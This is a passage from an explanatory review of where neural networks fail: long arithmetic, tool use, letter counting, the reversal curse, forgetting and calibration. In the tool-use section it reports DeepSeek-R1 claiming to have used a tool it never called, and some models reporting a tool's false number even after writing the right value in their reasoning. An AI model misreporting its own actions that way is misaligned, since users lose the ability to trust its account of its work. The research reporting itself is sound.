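| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. When models misaligned a number, they tended to shift it by as many digits as their tokens hold. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three digits, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. Single-digit tokens would presumably avoid GPT-5's trouble with numbers whose length is not a multiple of three, but the models that use them misaligned numbers more often overall.

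Mohsenvand's October test had 220 problems, 20 at each of 11 lengths, with the problems and the marking rule set in advance. The models in the table below used a high reasoning setting or the highest available, and could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

| Model | Sums of 10–100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) | Total (220) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
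| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 107 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 156 |

In nine of its 13 failures, Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens before finishing its answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished well within the token limit, and their wrong sums differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits.

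The newer scores are much higher, but better models are only one possible reason. Mohsenvand let the models reason at length, whereas Bie and colleagues asked for the answer alone. Neither study ran a leading model both ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the extra reasoning. The only model Mohsenvand tested both ways, the small Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems without reasoning and 3 with it, because it ran out of tokens on all the others.

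The October test also had far fewer sums. A model that gets 86% of sums right at a given length would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20.

### How rare mistakes add up

Two random digits can form 100 equally likely pairs. Ten of the pairs add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so about 19% of the columns in a random sum are at risk of a wrong carry. If a model gets each of these columns wrong with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting a sum with n such columns right is

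(1 − p)ⁿ

A 100-digit sum has about 19 columns at risk, and a 1,000-digit sum about 190.

| Error rate per column at risk | 100-digit sum correct | 1,000-digit sum correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 83% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% |

If a model makes errors a tenth as often, it can handle sums about ten times as long with the same accuracy. But any error rate above zero will produce failures if the numbers are long enough. If wrong carries were the only problem, GPT-6.1 Sol's 19 correct answers out of 20 at 1,000 digits would correspond to one error in about 3,700 columns at risk. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only 20 sums.

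Bie and colleagues tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 columns at risk. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, then counted how many of these columns the model got right before its first wrong carry. The counts were close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were less likely to fail at the last of the 15 columns. The formula doesn't cover misalignment, which can ruin a whole answer at once. Misalignment probably caused some of the October errors, since one wrong carry would rarely change hundreds of digits.

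In longer tasks, the error rate itself can rise. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. They then named one word per turn, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but by the 15th turn it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

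### Writing out the steps

Written reasoning lets a model complete much longer calculations. In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably complete even four additions in one turn without writing out steps. R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. These figures are the lengths at which a model still succeeds half the time, so they show how long a calculation it can sustain but not that it calculates exactly.

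Training a model on a standard method of multiplication does not necessarily make it more accurate. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, trained adapters for two Qwen models on worked examples of long multiplication, splitting a number into parts, or rounding and then correcting. In 864 comparisons with the original models, the adapters turned 5 wrong answers into right ones and 230 right answers into wrong ones. An adapter trained only on the general style of worked solutions also mostly made answers worse, so the methods themselves may not be the cause.

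### Running code

A computer program can add whole numbers of any practical length exactly. When a model can run code, the remaining risks are that it writes the wrong program, doesn't run one, or miscopies the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made the last two mistakes.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested when six open models use tools, on tasks that included arithmetic on numbers in the trillions. The models usually called tools too often. Instructing them to use tools sparingly reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, each call avoided on a hard task reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much as each call avoided on an easy task.

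Asking a model to consider first whether it needed a tool could also lower its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because the model wrote that it would call a tool but did not produce a valid call. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote that it had used a tool it had never called. A user who sees only the final text could easily mistake such an answer for a program's output.

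Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what happens when a calculation tool returns a wrong result. They used 300 problems in addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. With a working tool, the six models they checked averaged 99.8% accuracy. They then replaced the program's output with a false number between half and twice the correct value, sometimes with the wrong sign. Across 14 models, the final answer contained the false number in 35.5% of cases, ranging from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

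Without a tool, the models answered 85.3% of the problems correctly on average. On the problems they could solve alone, they adopted the tool's false number 33.5% of the time. Two Qwen models often wrote the right value in their reasoning but reported the wrong one. Six models adopted false output in 40.2% of cases when it appeared as a tool result, but in only 1.8% when the same output appeared as information from the user. Asking the models to check suspicious results with further tool calls reduced the rate for tool results from 40.2% to 30.4% without lowering accuracy when the tool worked.

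Working computers rarely get a sum wrong, so these rates do not estimate everyday error. But a program with the wrong formula also produces a plausible wrong number, and many of these models might pass it on without a warning.

### Checking every possible step

Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, does exact arithmetic inside a network. It uses the small Qwen3.5-0.8B model with an adapter. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model a picture of three cells at a time. The model outputs the digit, the carry and the next operation, as needed. The program writes these on the grid and moves to the next three cells, without giving the model any record of its earlier steps.

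This leaves a limited number of possible inputs, which Mohsenvand calls views. For addition, the carry cell is blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or holds one of ten digits, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. Subtraction also needs 242 views, multiplication needs 1,553, and division and square roots together add 409, for a total of 2,446.

The sum 44445 + 55555 needs only three different views, apart from the empty one that ends the calculation. The first column contains 5 and 5, each of the next four contains 4, 5 and a carry of 1, and the last contains only a carry. Putting a thousand 4s in front of the first number and a thousand 5s in front of the second would repeat the middle view a thousand more times without creating a new one.

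Checking all the views therefore covers numbers of every length. If the model gets every view right, its first step leaves the sheet exactly as the correct method would. The program then shows the correct second view, which the model also gets right, and so on for every later step. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. All 2,446 views passed in a 3.5-minute check on the laptop that ran the model, and the system then solved all 220 problems in the October comparison.

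The check also measures how far the right output's score is ahead of the next best, because the same network can produce slightly different scores on different hardware. The smallest lead was 3.02, so no answer could change unless some score moved by at least 1.51. Processing many views together moved scores by up to 1.09 in the tests. Heavier compression can change scores more. In an earlier version of the adapter, storing each weight in 4 bits turned one lead of 9.4 into a deficit of 8.9.

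### Why ordinary tests cannot give the same guarantee

When each step can read all the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought, the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests can then rule out errors, by constructing networks that look up the right answer but also add a small amount to the score of a wrong one. This amount grows with the number of earlier steps. For any finite set of tests, there is such a network in which the amount is too small to change the answer in any test but large enough to cause an error in some longer calculation.

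The proof shows that no test, however long, can rule out such a flaw, but it doesn't show that real language models have one. A proof based on the network's weights might rule it out, but nobody has produced such a proof for a large model doing arithmetic in this way.

Sketchpad's guarantee also has limits. It covers only the model's steps. Ordinary code lays out the numbers, moves the view, copies digits and controls the longer procedures for division and square roots, and the proof in Lean assumes that this code and the school methods it follows are correct. The guarantee requires rechecking every view on a new graphics processor, but by default the software rechecks only the tenth with the smallest leads. The conversational version must also turn a question into a calculation, and it got this wrong for about 7% of new word problems.

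An ordinary program could store the 2,446 answers and run much faster than the model, which took seven seconds for a typical division to ten decimal places. Without its adapter, the model got only 12 of the views right, so the training mostly taught it a table. I think a calculator is the better choice for anyone who only needs the answer. Sketchpad is useful because it shows what a network needs to be exact at every length.

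The same kind of check can apply outside arithmetic. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a version of Llama 4 correctly apply all 1,857 rules of a simple system that can carry out any computation, given enough memory. An automated search produced the prompt by using the model's failures to improve the instructions, without further training the model.

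### Calculation in real problems

Applied problems also require choosing the right calculation. For example, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research problems, most of which a leading specialist could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run code, for less than $3 per problem on average. With code but no web search, it got 46.

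The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors were in the experts' solutions. With web search, it failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No model solved that problem. Without web search, it also wrongly rejected two problems as impossible.

Weaker models mostly failed in setting up the physics. In one problem about four-dimensional spacetime, two of them used formulas for five dimensions. Running code can't prevent this mistake, because the program will accurately calculate whatever formula it is given. Each model attempted the problems only once. The marking covered only the final numbers, so the scores do not show whether every step was sound.

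A year earlier, chat apps did much worse on everyday calculations. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on 500 problems in areas such as finance, health and physics, and they got between 45% and 63% right. One question asked how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27, but ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65.

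These results need some caution because most of the researchers worked for Omni Calculator, a company that publishes online calculators, and an answer had to match the company's own to the last displayed digit to count as correct. Rounding problems accounted for 35% of the errors, and calculation mistakes for 33%. The physics test had different questions and used newer models with tools, so the difference between the two scores does not measure progress over the year.

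### Numbers in pictures and speech

Balter and colleagues found that calculation was the main difficulty even when problems were presented as images or audio, which models could also misinterpret. They prepared 10,000 multiplications as text and images, and as audio for models that could accept it. In separate checks, the models recognized the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even when they could not multiply them reliably.

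Balter and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36 this gives 4 × 4 = 16, and for two four-digit numbers without zeros it gives 64. They estimated the difficulty at which each model's accuracy fell to 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was about 53 for both text and images, and 54 for audio.

Some other models were more sensitive to the format. GPT-5.4 had 50% accuracy at a difficulty of 69 for typed digits, 67 for pictures of digits, and 61 for pictures of numbers written as words. For Grok 4.20, that difficulty fell from 70 for typed digits to 51 for pictures of number words.

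Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any format up to a difficulty of 100, though it wrote at least ten times as much as the other models. It began to fail at about 360, roughly the difficulty of two ten-digit numbers. All the pictures and recordings were clean and computer-generated, so the results may not carry over to handwriting, photographs of receipts or speech in a noisy room.

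## Do these failures have a common cause?

No single cause explains brittleness, forgetting and arithmetic errors, but three causes could plausibly be shared: training rewards average performance, networks store different things in overlapping weights and features, and networks learn patterns that fit the data instead of procedures that hold for every input. Each cause implies a different remedy, so experiments that change one thing at a time can help separate them. Two other well-known failures, miscounting letters and failing to reverse a fact, provide a further check on these explanations.

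### Training for the average

If average-case training were the cause, networks would fail mainly on inputs that contribute little to the training loss, and giving those inputs more weight would help. This does help with brittleness, which worst-group training and adversarial training reduce. But a better objective is not enough, since even the most robust CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images.

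Catastrophic forgetting also fits this explanation if the average covers only the current training data. Old data then has no weight in the average, and replay helps by giving it some weight.

The failure at multiplication can't be explained by training that gives rare cases too little weight, because Bai and colleagues' small networks failed on typical problems. A network of the same size succeeded once its training included intermediate results.

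### Overlapping storage

If overlap between features caused these failures, networks with more room for each feature should fail less. Toy networks with enough dimensions did resist attack, although something else contributed in image classifiers. Lack of room can't explain the failed multiplications, because a network of the same size learned the task. Wen and colleagues suspect that overlap adds noise to carries in long sums, but they did not test this by changing the overlap.

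The gradient calculation shows that new training causes forgetting when it overlaps with what the network learned before, but it doesn't show that superposition is the cause. Two studies from 2026 tested the link between superposition and forgetting directly.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained toy networks on a series of tasks built from known features. In one version, the network had to compress 50 features into nine units. They measured a feature's strength by the length of its vector wᵢ, and its overlap with the others by

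Sᵢ = Σ (wⱼ · vᵢ)², summed over all j other than i

where vᵢ is the feature's direction. Features faded fastest when they were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features lasted even when the overlap was high. When each input contained fewer features, overlap increased but forgetting did not always follow. The networks used replay throughout, and the researchers tracked the strength of features and not accuracy, so the result may not carry over to unprotected networks.

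In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of damage. A feature can turn towards others and overlap with them more, it can shrink, or it can move while later layers keep reading it in its old direction. In their toy model, forgetting was worst when tasks activated the same features but used them differently. When tasks used separate features, the old features received no gradient and mostly survived.

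Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time. As accuracy on the earlier pairs fell, the important features shrank, but overlap hardly changed. Rebuilding the output layer to match the moved features restored accuracy only for the first pair, so a mismatch between the features and the output layer was not the main problem either. They call these results preliminary. They also saw more overlap when the network had to choose among all the classes it had learned so far. Overlap seems to make features easier to lose but not to determine whether the network loses them.

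### Patterns instead of procedures

A network that has learned patterns should do well on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones. Networks that use shortcuts to recognize images or rules of thumb to add numbers both fit this description. Counting is a cleaner test because the only rule is to add one for each item.

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 versions of language models to count the identical letters in a list, such as "a, a, a", without tools. They lengthened the list until the average error reached 5% of its length. Every model reached this limit on lists far shorter than the text it could accept. Around its limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched abruptly from exact answers to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, whereas occasional slips in a step-by-step count would have produced small errors that grew slowly.

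Gemma 3 27B first failed to count correctly at 27 items. Dai and Fan found a quantity inside the model that rose regularly with the count but stopped following this pattern where the answers went wrong. Changing the letter or the separator moved the counting limit for several models, which should not happen if they had a general counter. Reasoning versions used many more tokens but counted little further. GPT-5.4-mini made more counting errors when it also had to answer a reasoning or coding question, while irrelevant code of the same length raised errors less. The two tasks may therefore compete for the same internal resources, which would connect the counting failure to overlapping storage.

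*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports a similar limit for pictures. Two Gemini models counted dots reliably up to about 150 and mostly undercounted beyond that.

Despite these results, networks can learn some procedures. Bai and colleagues' network learned exact four-digit multiplication from worked steps, and Mohsenvand's network learned steps that work for numbers of any length, although an outside program moved it from one step to the next. The pattern hypothesis explains little about forgetting, because gradient descent changes the weights in the same way whether they encode a general rule or a list of special cases.

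### Counting the letters in a word

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that the network receives tokens instead of letters. In *CharBench* (2025), GPT-4o scored highest of the models tested, averaging 70.7% on questions about the letters in words. Counting a given letter was the easiest kind of question, and finding a letter's position was harder.

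Newer models usually count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but can fail on close variants. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), misspelled and made-up words still caused errors in leading models in November 2025. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could count the r's in "strawberry". A reporter for the technology site TechRadar (2026) then asked GPT-5.5 how many r's are in "cranberry", and it answered two instead of three. The contrast suggests that the model had learned the answer for "strawberry", though a single trial can't give an error rate.

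*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models more systematically. One task was to count the characters in a word or random string. Qwen3.5 got 69.8% right with 2 billion weights, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Across models answering without reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so the way the text is split may not explain the whole drop.

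The models counted letters in random strings more accurately than in English words with the same number of tokens. Under the pattern hypothesis, English should have been easier because it is more familiar. Token length is a better explanation, because tokens averaged 3.2 letters in English but only 1.9 in random strings. The models did far worse at copying out the text between two character positions in a long document, where the best model got 6.75% right.

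Tokens make letter counting harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. If software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the network must have learned that they contain one, zero and two r's, and then add those numbers.

Language models do store some information about spelling. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 open models with up to 14 billion weights. In all of them, a simple classifier could often read a word's first, last and most frequent letters from the model's internal representation of the word, even when the text contained no question about spelling. Asking about a letter added a second signal in the later layers, which was stronger in larger models. The stored information did not reliably increase with size,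 so larger models may mainly be better at using it.

Spelling a word out does not always help a model count its letters. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model spelled "strawberry" correctly but answered 6 or 8 after long written traces, because it reported another total from the text. This error looks more like interference than missing knowledge.

### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each with 30 paraphrases, and then tested whether it could name the person from a description. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right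 name in 96.7% of tests. When they put the name first, it never did, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they can apply the inverse relation but have trouble retrieving a stored fact in the reverse direction.

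The problem persists in newer models. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented people, and it failed to reverse the facts even with 16 attempts per question. Training it further to reason in writing helped somewhat, but its accuracy stayed well below what it achieved with the facts in its prompt. To find a diver who had swum with a mythical Kraken, the model recalled one person after another and compared each description with the question. This method works only if the model recalls the right person and checks the match correctly.

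The order of the training text is a large part of the cause. A model trained only to predict the description from the name gets no training signal for predicting the name from the description. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, which suffer less from the problem. It also notes that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". A dog is a mammal, for example, but a mammal need not be a dog, so a fair test has to use relations with a valid inverse.

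Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer evidence for overlapping storage. When they gave every person and relation its own internal representation, with no name made of shared tokens, standard transformers learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. Their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the correct answer always ranked first.

When names are made of shared tokens, learning about one person also changes what the network stores about another:

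Δa = −η ‖α‖² g_a − η (α · β) g_b

Here a and b represent two people, α and β are the activity patterns that produce these representations, g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss for each, and η is the learning rate. The second term moves a in a direction meant for b, by an amount that depends on the overlap α · β. The same kind of dot product determines how much new training damages old knowledge. Wang and Sun also built a modified model that could reverse facts about people with invented two-token names, and it did worse as more of the names shared a token. Overlap therefore contributes to both forgetting and the reversal curse, although word order also matters for the reversal curse.

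### Are the failures fundamental?

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sees the failures as signs that AI systems don't understand the world as people do. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she accepts that AI has won gold medals in mathematics and helped to solve long-standing problems. But the systems' strange errors and poor generalisation suggest to her that any internal models of the world they have "are not like ours". She attributes the difference to how the systems learn, since people actively seek information, have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In 2023 he had argued that a network trained to predict text learns a model of the world.

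The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likewise argues that language models have lasting weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation. He often cites the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time. In a 2025 study by Apple, reasoning models could solve the puzzle with few disks but not with many.

A model that stayed reliable on newly invented variants and much longer problems, without tools or training on those tasks, would count against this view. Some results already point that way, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on thousand-digit sums. GPT-6 Astra's success in physics is weaker evidence, because it could run code and search the web. Such reliability would not fully answer Mitchell's argument, which also concerns how a system learns. Losing count of a long list doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, since people also lose count.

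Others treat the failures as engineering problems. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reject the idea that the reversal curse is a built-in limit. Changing the mix of training data raised a billion-weight model's rate of correct reversals from almost zero to about 50%. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts this way. Similarly, minimaxir (2025) argues that if language models were fundamentally incapable of counting letters, all of them would fail at it, not just GPT-5.

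Larni and colleagues' results for models of different sizes support this position, as does Dai and Fan's finding that newer models often count further. The position would be weaker if the limits stopped moving as models and training improved, or if repairs worked only for the examples used in training, as may have happened with "cranberry". Chaudhry and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, suspect that reversal exposes deeper flaws in the transformer design and in next-token prediction, and they recommend exploring alternatives to both.

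Marcus proposes joining networks to exact software, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Belle and Marcus (2026) call it the most promising route to systems that both recognise patterns and reason reliably in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a Tufts University experiment on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. A network combined with a planning program solved 95% of three-block problems, compared with 34% for the best network-only system. It also solved 78% of four-block problems, a size it had not been trained on, while the two network-only systems solved none. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built the hybrid for this kind of task and that the approach is only a starting point.

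The case for hybrids would weaken if networks alone became equally reliable at exact tasks for a similar cost, or if most errors came from parts of the work that exact software can't check. There is already some evidence for the second possibility, since weaker models in the physics test often set up the problem wrongly, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested often repeated a tool's false results.

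## Does a network show when it is wrong?

A network only partly shows when it is wrong. It is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but its confidence is often far too high and is least reliable on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Some errors, such as the wrong thousand-digit sums, come with no warning.

The last layer of an image classifier produces a score z for each possible answer. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

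pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all answers j

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The probabilities add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, so even for a photograph of a teapot, the network divides the full 100% among cat, dog and horse. A high probability means only that one score is well ahead of the others.

### Calibration

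A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 of them are right. The gap is 15 percentage points. To get a single figure for a whole test, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If the same network also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are right, that group has no gap, and the overall calibration error is only 3.75 points. The average understates the error in the high-confidence group, whose answers users are least likely to check.

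Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 4.85 points for a five-layer network and 16.53 points for a 110-layer network. Their likely explanation is that a large network soon classifies almost every training picture correctly, after which training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence.

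They also found a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number T. With T = 2, the scores above become 2, 1 and 0, and the probability of "cat" falls to 66.5%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Choosing T on a separate set of labelled pictures cut the larger network's error from 16.53 points to 1.26. The method relies on later pictures coming from the same source as the ones used to choose T.

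### How well calibrated are language models?

Two common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model are to read the probability of the answer's tokens and to ask the model to state a percentage. The model generates the stated percentage as text, so it may differ from the token probabilities.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on four-option questions before and after instruction tuning. The table gives the calibration error, in points, of the larger model from each of three families.

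| Model | Token probabilities, before | After | Stated percentage, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 40.4 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 52.1 | 67.7 |

Across the six models, tuning raised accuracy by about 5 points and the calibration error of the token probabilities by about 16 points. The stated percentages look especially bad because the models had to rate each of the four options separately. Only one option in four is right, so a model that rated every option at 90% would have an error of 65 points. Four of the six tuned models did worse.

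The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the measure of confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

It is unclear whether stated confidence or token probabilities are generally better. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, without special training, stated confidence values cluster on a few numbers and separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

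Leading models also vary in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. On proof problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had calibration errors of 12 or 13 points, while other models were often off by 70 to 90. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 41% of the problems, so good calibration does not require high accuracy.

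Overconfidence was also severe in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Choosing problems by their high estimates tends to select overestimates, which probably widened the gap. The model gave these estimates before it tried the problems. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes this kind of confidence, which is about whether a model will solve a question, from confidence after reasoning, which is about one particular answer.

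Reasoning usually improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models without reasoning in 33 of 36 comparisons. But in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning limit increased from 0 to 384 tokens. That test compared the model's confidence with that of human experts, not with a record of right and wrong answers, which may explain why the results conflict.

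*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports mixed results on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting. Newer models do not always score better. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation.

Developers can also train models directly for calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after such training, a model was as accurate as before and had low confidence in most of its wrong answers.

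### Unfamiliar and attacked inputs

A network's confidence is least accurate under distribution shift because the network learns how reliable its cues are from its training data. The network that told cows from camels by background and shape, for example, is perfectly calibrated on its training photographs if it combines the two cues correctly.

At the zoo, where every animal stands on grass, the network classifies them all as cows. Its confidence is 99.4% when the shape also looks like a cow's and 68% when the shape looks like a camel's. Each case covers half the animals, so its average confidence is about 84%, but its accuracy is 50%. The network itself has not changed, and temperature scaling on the old photographs would not have corrected this overconfidence.

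A network's confidence is even less reliable under a deliberate attack. The attacker raises the score of a wrong answer, and softmax computes the confidence from the same scores, so a successful attack can make the network both wrong and confident. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with altered images of digits.

A separate detector can try to flag unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the network's answer. It gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that it can make two kinds of error, flagging a familiar input or missing an unfamiliar one. Researchers summarise its quality with AUROC, the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

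The results depend heavily on the task:

| Task | Source | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures | *AOE* (2026) | About 75–78% |
| Noticing changed conditions for agents trained by trial and error | *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) | 54% to 87%, depending on the detector |
| Flagging unreliable predictions about materials | *MOOD* (2026) | 50–53% on average |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hard to tell apart because both contain similar small photographs, though of different objects. A detector that scored 76.7% on this pair reached 99.9% on another collection. Across the 264 settings in the materials tests, the detectors missed most unreliable predictions. Detection is difficult partly because unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a network gets wrong.

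Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs produces many false alarms when such inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so about 98% of its warnings are false.

### Why language models make things up

A fabrication, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

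Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a particular person's birthday cannot work it out. It could give each date a probability of about 1/365, which would be perfectly calibrated. But the software then draws one date, and the resulting sentence looks as definite as one about Einstein's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by using a language model as a classifier. They count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, then test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones. They prove that

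share of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Both of these terms are usually small. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and pre-training pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ could lower its loss simply by rescaling its probabilities. For facts the model cannot infer, the classifier does little better than a coin toss. Its error rate is then close to 50%, and nearly all the model's statements of such facts will be false.

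For arbitrary facts, the proof puts the minimum error rate at roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's result that the share of things seen only once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen.

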